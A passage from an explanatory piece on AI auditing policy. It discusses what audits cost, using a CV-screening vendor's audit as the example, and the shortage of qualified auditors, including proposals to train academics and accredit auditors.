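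These figures are for frontier AI, and many companies need much less. The CV vendor's auditor checked 59 approvals and tested the system on 500 pairs of CVs, which a small team could do in weeks. The ten employers could share the cost, and each would then need to check only its own cut-off and how its recruiters use the scores. Desai argues that requirements should match the risk, because an audit that small developers can't afford would leave part of the market unexamined.

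A shortage of auditors may be a harder problem than the cost of audits. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and considers the case for turning it into a profession. If lawmakers required thorough audits of every AI company at once, auditors would be tempted to skip steps to meet the demand. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills, and creating an accreditation programme with separate qualifications for subjects such as biosecurity. Until there are more auditors, regulators could ask for full audits where a failure would do the most harm and accept a few well-chosen tests elsewhere.
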